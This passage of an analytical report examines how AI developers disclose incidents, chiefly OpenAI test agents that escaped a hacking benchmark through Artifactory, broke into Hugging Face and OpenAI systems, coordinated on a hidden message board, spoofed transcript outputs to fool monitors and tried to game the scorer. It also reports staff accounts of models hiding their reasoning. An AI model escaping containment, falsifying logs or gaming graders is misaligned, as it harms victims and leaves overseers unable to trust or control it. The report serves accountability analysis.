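| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | The victim's detection of the attack | 28 July and 26 August |
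| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | | Yes, but no date | | | |
| OpenAI, German wiki | June and possibly earlier | | | Outside researchers, by 7 September | Their own investigation | OpenAI confirmed its role |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | | | Anthropic, 30 July | | A fourth incident, in September |

None of these accounts gives the dates left blank. A disclosure lag starts when the developer learns of an event, so only the first row has the dates needed to calculate one. For the other rows, the reader can work out only how long the public waited after the event, which was at least 91 days from the first of Anthropic's break-ins and at least 69 days from the deletions on the wiki. A developer that discovered an event late may still have disclosed it immediately.

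These four cases are a small sample. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to the same report, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

### When the clock starts

OpenAI's lag on Hugging Face depends on which event starts the clock.

| Clock starts | Until OpenAI told Hugging Face | Until OpenAI told the public |
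|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins, 11 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| Security alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 1 day | 2 days |
| OpenAI connects the alert to Hugging Face, 20 July | Same day | 1 day |

OpenAI admitted its role very soon after discovering it, but a company managing its image would have done the same, because there was little to gain by waiting. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that this had already been done. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers while investigating, so it would probably have identified the attacker soon.

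The wiki is a harder test because nobody outside OpenAI had yet traced the agents to the company, and it apparently stayed silent. The episode was also much less serious. OpenAI signed a European code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki are neither. OpenAI said afterwards that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks. The contrast could mean that the company discloses when it expects to be caught, or that it discloses only what it considers serious. Its response to a serious incident that was hard for outsiders to trace would help distinguish between these explanations.

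The 20 July date also leaves out some earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found that the agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board and a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

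These warnings all came before the Hugging Face attack, so they don't lengthen the lag for that case. They show that OpenAI had an incident of its own by 27 June, which it told the public about in August, at least 39 days later.

### From the July statement to the August report

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail than OpenAI's first account of the attack contained, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Readers can compare the first account with later versions to see what it lacked.

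On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The claim of internal discovery was true of the 19 July alert, but the claim of isolation is hard to reconcile with the August report, which describes agents reaching the internet through Artifactory from 26 May onwards. The people who wrote the July statement may not have heard about the May sighting, since the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the message board's significance either. One of the outside investigators later wrote that she began work assuming a few agents had escaped separately, not that so many were working together.

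On 28 July, OpenAI updated its account of the incident. It had described one of the attacking models as "pre-release", but now called it a research prototype that it had never meant to release, which was more reassuring. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services, which made the incident look worse. The corrections would be suspicious if they had all favoured the company. But any thorough investigation also produces corrections that make an incident look worse, so their presence here reveals little about whether the first version was sincere.

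In the same update, OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report adds that on 19 July agents running a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The July statement remains true because it covered only Hugging Face, but a reader worried about Astra would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. OpenAI may not yet have known which model was responsible for the later break-in.

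OpenAI's own dates confirm one important claim from unnamed sources, reported in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. The attack ended on 13 July, and the company made the connection on 20 July.

### Two reports on the same day

METR and Redwood Research published their account of the agents' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, and neither side had confirmed the other's claims.

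| Subject | OpenAI's technical report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Agents' instructions | Not given | Described but not quoted |
| Agents' messages | Two short examples, one of them hypothetical | Many, quoted or paraphrased |
| Main motive | Finding the test's solutions | Learning how the automatic scorer worked |
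| Tampering with records | No attempt that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts altered in places |
| Warnings before the attack | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Almost entirely outside its scope |
| Break-in at OpenAI on 19 July | Described | Outside its scope |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the messages its staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. She found Hugging Face's post-mortem more technical. Her criticism is fair to the report but less fair to OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes several messages and extracts from the agents' reasoning, and explains the agents' interest in the scorer.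 Neither document gives the number of agents or the prompt.

Hugging Face's records were no better than OpenAI's report as evidence of the agents' motive. Hugging Face, the victim, had logged more than 17,000 events, and Fortune (2026), describing its post-mortem, concluded that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. The logs showed what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts. There, METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers and then wanted to learn how to make them look legitimate. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared them to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage. Even an independent outside record can therefore mislead about matters it doesn't cover.

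The two accounts of tampering are hard to reconcile. METR describes a transcript in which an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly substituted another command. METR thinks a human or automatic reviewer would have read transcripts like these. OpenAI may have examined different runs. It may also have meant only that no agent erased earlier entries, which METR did not see happen either, but in that case OpenAI's sentence was too broad. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such logs to supervise agents.

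METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, the models had produced correct answers to between about 70 and 160 tasks that they could not have solved as intended, which neither report states. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent got its answer, so the company's scores on this test may overstate its models' hacking skill.

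The most damaging facts about OpenAI's staff, including the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, appear in OpenAI's own report. The investigators would not have published that decision, because OpenAI's response was outside their scope. Disclosing it went against OpenAI's interests and carried some legal risk, because critics, including Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, were already asking why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The admission is good evidence of openness on this point, though many employees knew about the warnings and could have revealed them.

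OpenAI did not make the admission easy to find. The report's introduction says suspicious activity was detected on 19 July, and the table of key events at the end omits both the May sighting and the 27 June alert. A reader of only those two parts would think that OpenAI had its first warning on 5 July. The blog post mentions the May sighting but not the June alert. It is blunter about the lesson, though, saying that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, where the technical report says they "could" have.

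Some outsiders wanted the original records rather than a summary. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. OpenAI had a reason not to publish the logs in full, since they contain methods for breaking into other systems. But it could show them privately to a congressional committee, much as it had shown transcripts to METR.

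### Employees as a source

Staff know about incidents that have no outside victim to report them. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI chat forum. Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024) reports that the company told its employees in April but did not inform outside authorities, because its executives reasoned that the hacker had not reached the systems that house its AI. The public learned of the hack about fifteen months later, when two people spoke anonymously to The New York Times.

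The same newspaper report described the disputed dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher. After the breach, he had sent the board a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company said his concerns had not led to it. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute from the two statements, because a company might fire someone for a real breach of confidentiality and also be glad to see a critic go. It would help to know how the company treated employees who leaked flattering news, or who shared similar documents without having complained.

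Dismissals also affect what other employees are willing to say, and so do contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it. While such terms apply, silence from former employees is poor evidence that they have nothing to criticise. California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff at AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to staff who go to a newspaper, so the public may hear less than regulators do.

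In November 2026 Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also said that the models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety.

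The staff accounts partly match OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring and Anthropic's warning to investors about models that conceal their objectives. They describe the problem as worse than the companies do, but leave out the model names, test conditions and failure rates that a reader would need to check this. A good system card should include those details.

As IBTimes UK relays them, the companies' replies did not dispute the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. A company that thought its staff were wrong would have had good reason to say so, particularly Anthropic, whose shares fell below their offering price for the first time that day. But a flat denial could have prompted the sources to produce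 documents, so a cautious company might have avoided one whether or not the claim was true.

### Why a leak can mislead

People who leak are not a random sample of employees. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them, two dozen sources would be about one in 400, and Axios could have found that many even if nearly all their colleagues felt comfortable. Having that many sources makes it unlikely that the story came from one person with a grudge, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem if several were repeating the same internal rumour.

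Sources also have their own motives. Some may want stricter regulation or may be losing an argument inside the company. Others hold shares that could lose value after an alarming story, which is a reason to believe them. But a story about an uncontrollably powerful model can also work as advertising. Reporters usually know who their sources are and can weigh these motives, but readers have to trust them to do so. A document is easier to judge than an opinion because readers can check its date and see whether the company disputes its authenticity. It can still mislead if, for example, the leaker withheld an executive's reply to it.

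Judging a company by its number of reported incidents is risky because the number depends on how many it detects. If two developers each have 40 incidents, and one detects 75% of them while the other detects 10%, the first can report 30 and the second only 4. The more careful developer then looks more than seven times as bad. OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since July, so its reported incidents should increase even if its agents behave no worse.

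It is more informative to ask how many of the incidents that outsiders discovered had already appeared in the developer's own disclosures. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches:

estimated total = (incidents the developer disclosed × incidents outsiders found) / incidents on both lists

Suppose a developer has disclosed 20 incidents and outsiders have found 10, 4 of which the developer also disclosed. That overlap suggests that the developer has disclosed about 40% of its incidents, which puts the total at about 50. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If the developer mainly discloses incidents that outsiders are about to find, the overlap will be larger and the developer will look more open than it is. OpenAI's two best-known cases of 2026 became public through outsiders first, but two cases are far too few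 for this calculation.

Companies may also delay disclosure for honest reasons. Investigators may need time to understand an attack, and police may ask a victim to keep quiet. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI did not name the software whose flaw had let its agents out. It named Artifactory a week later, after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Naming it sooner could have helped criminals attack other companies that used it. That was a good reason to withhold the name, but OpenAI could still have disclosed, without describing the method, that agents had been getting onto the internet since May.
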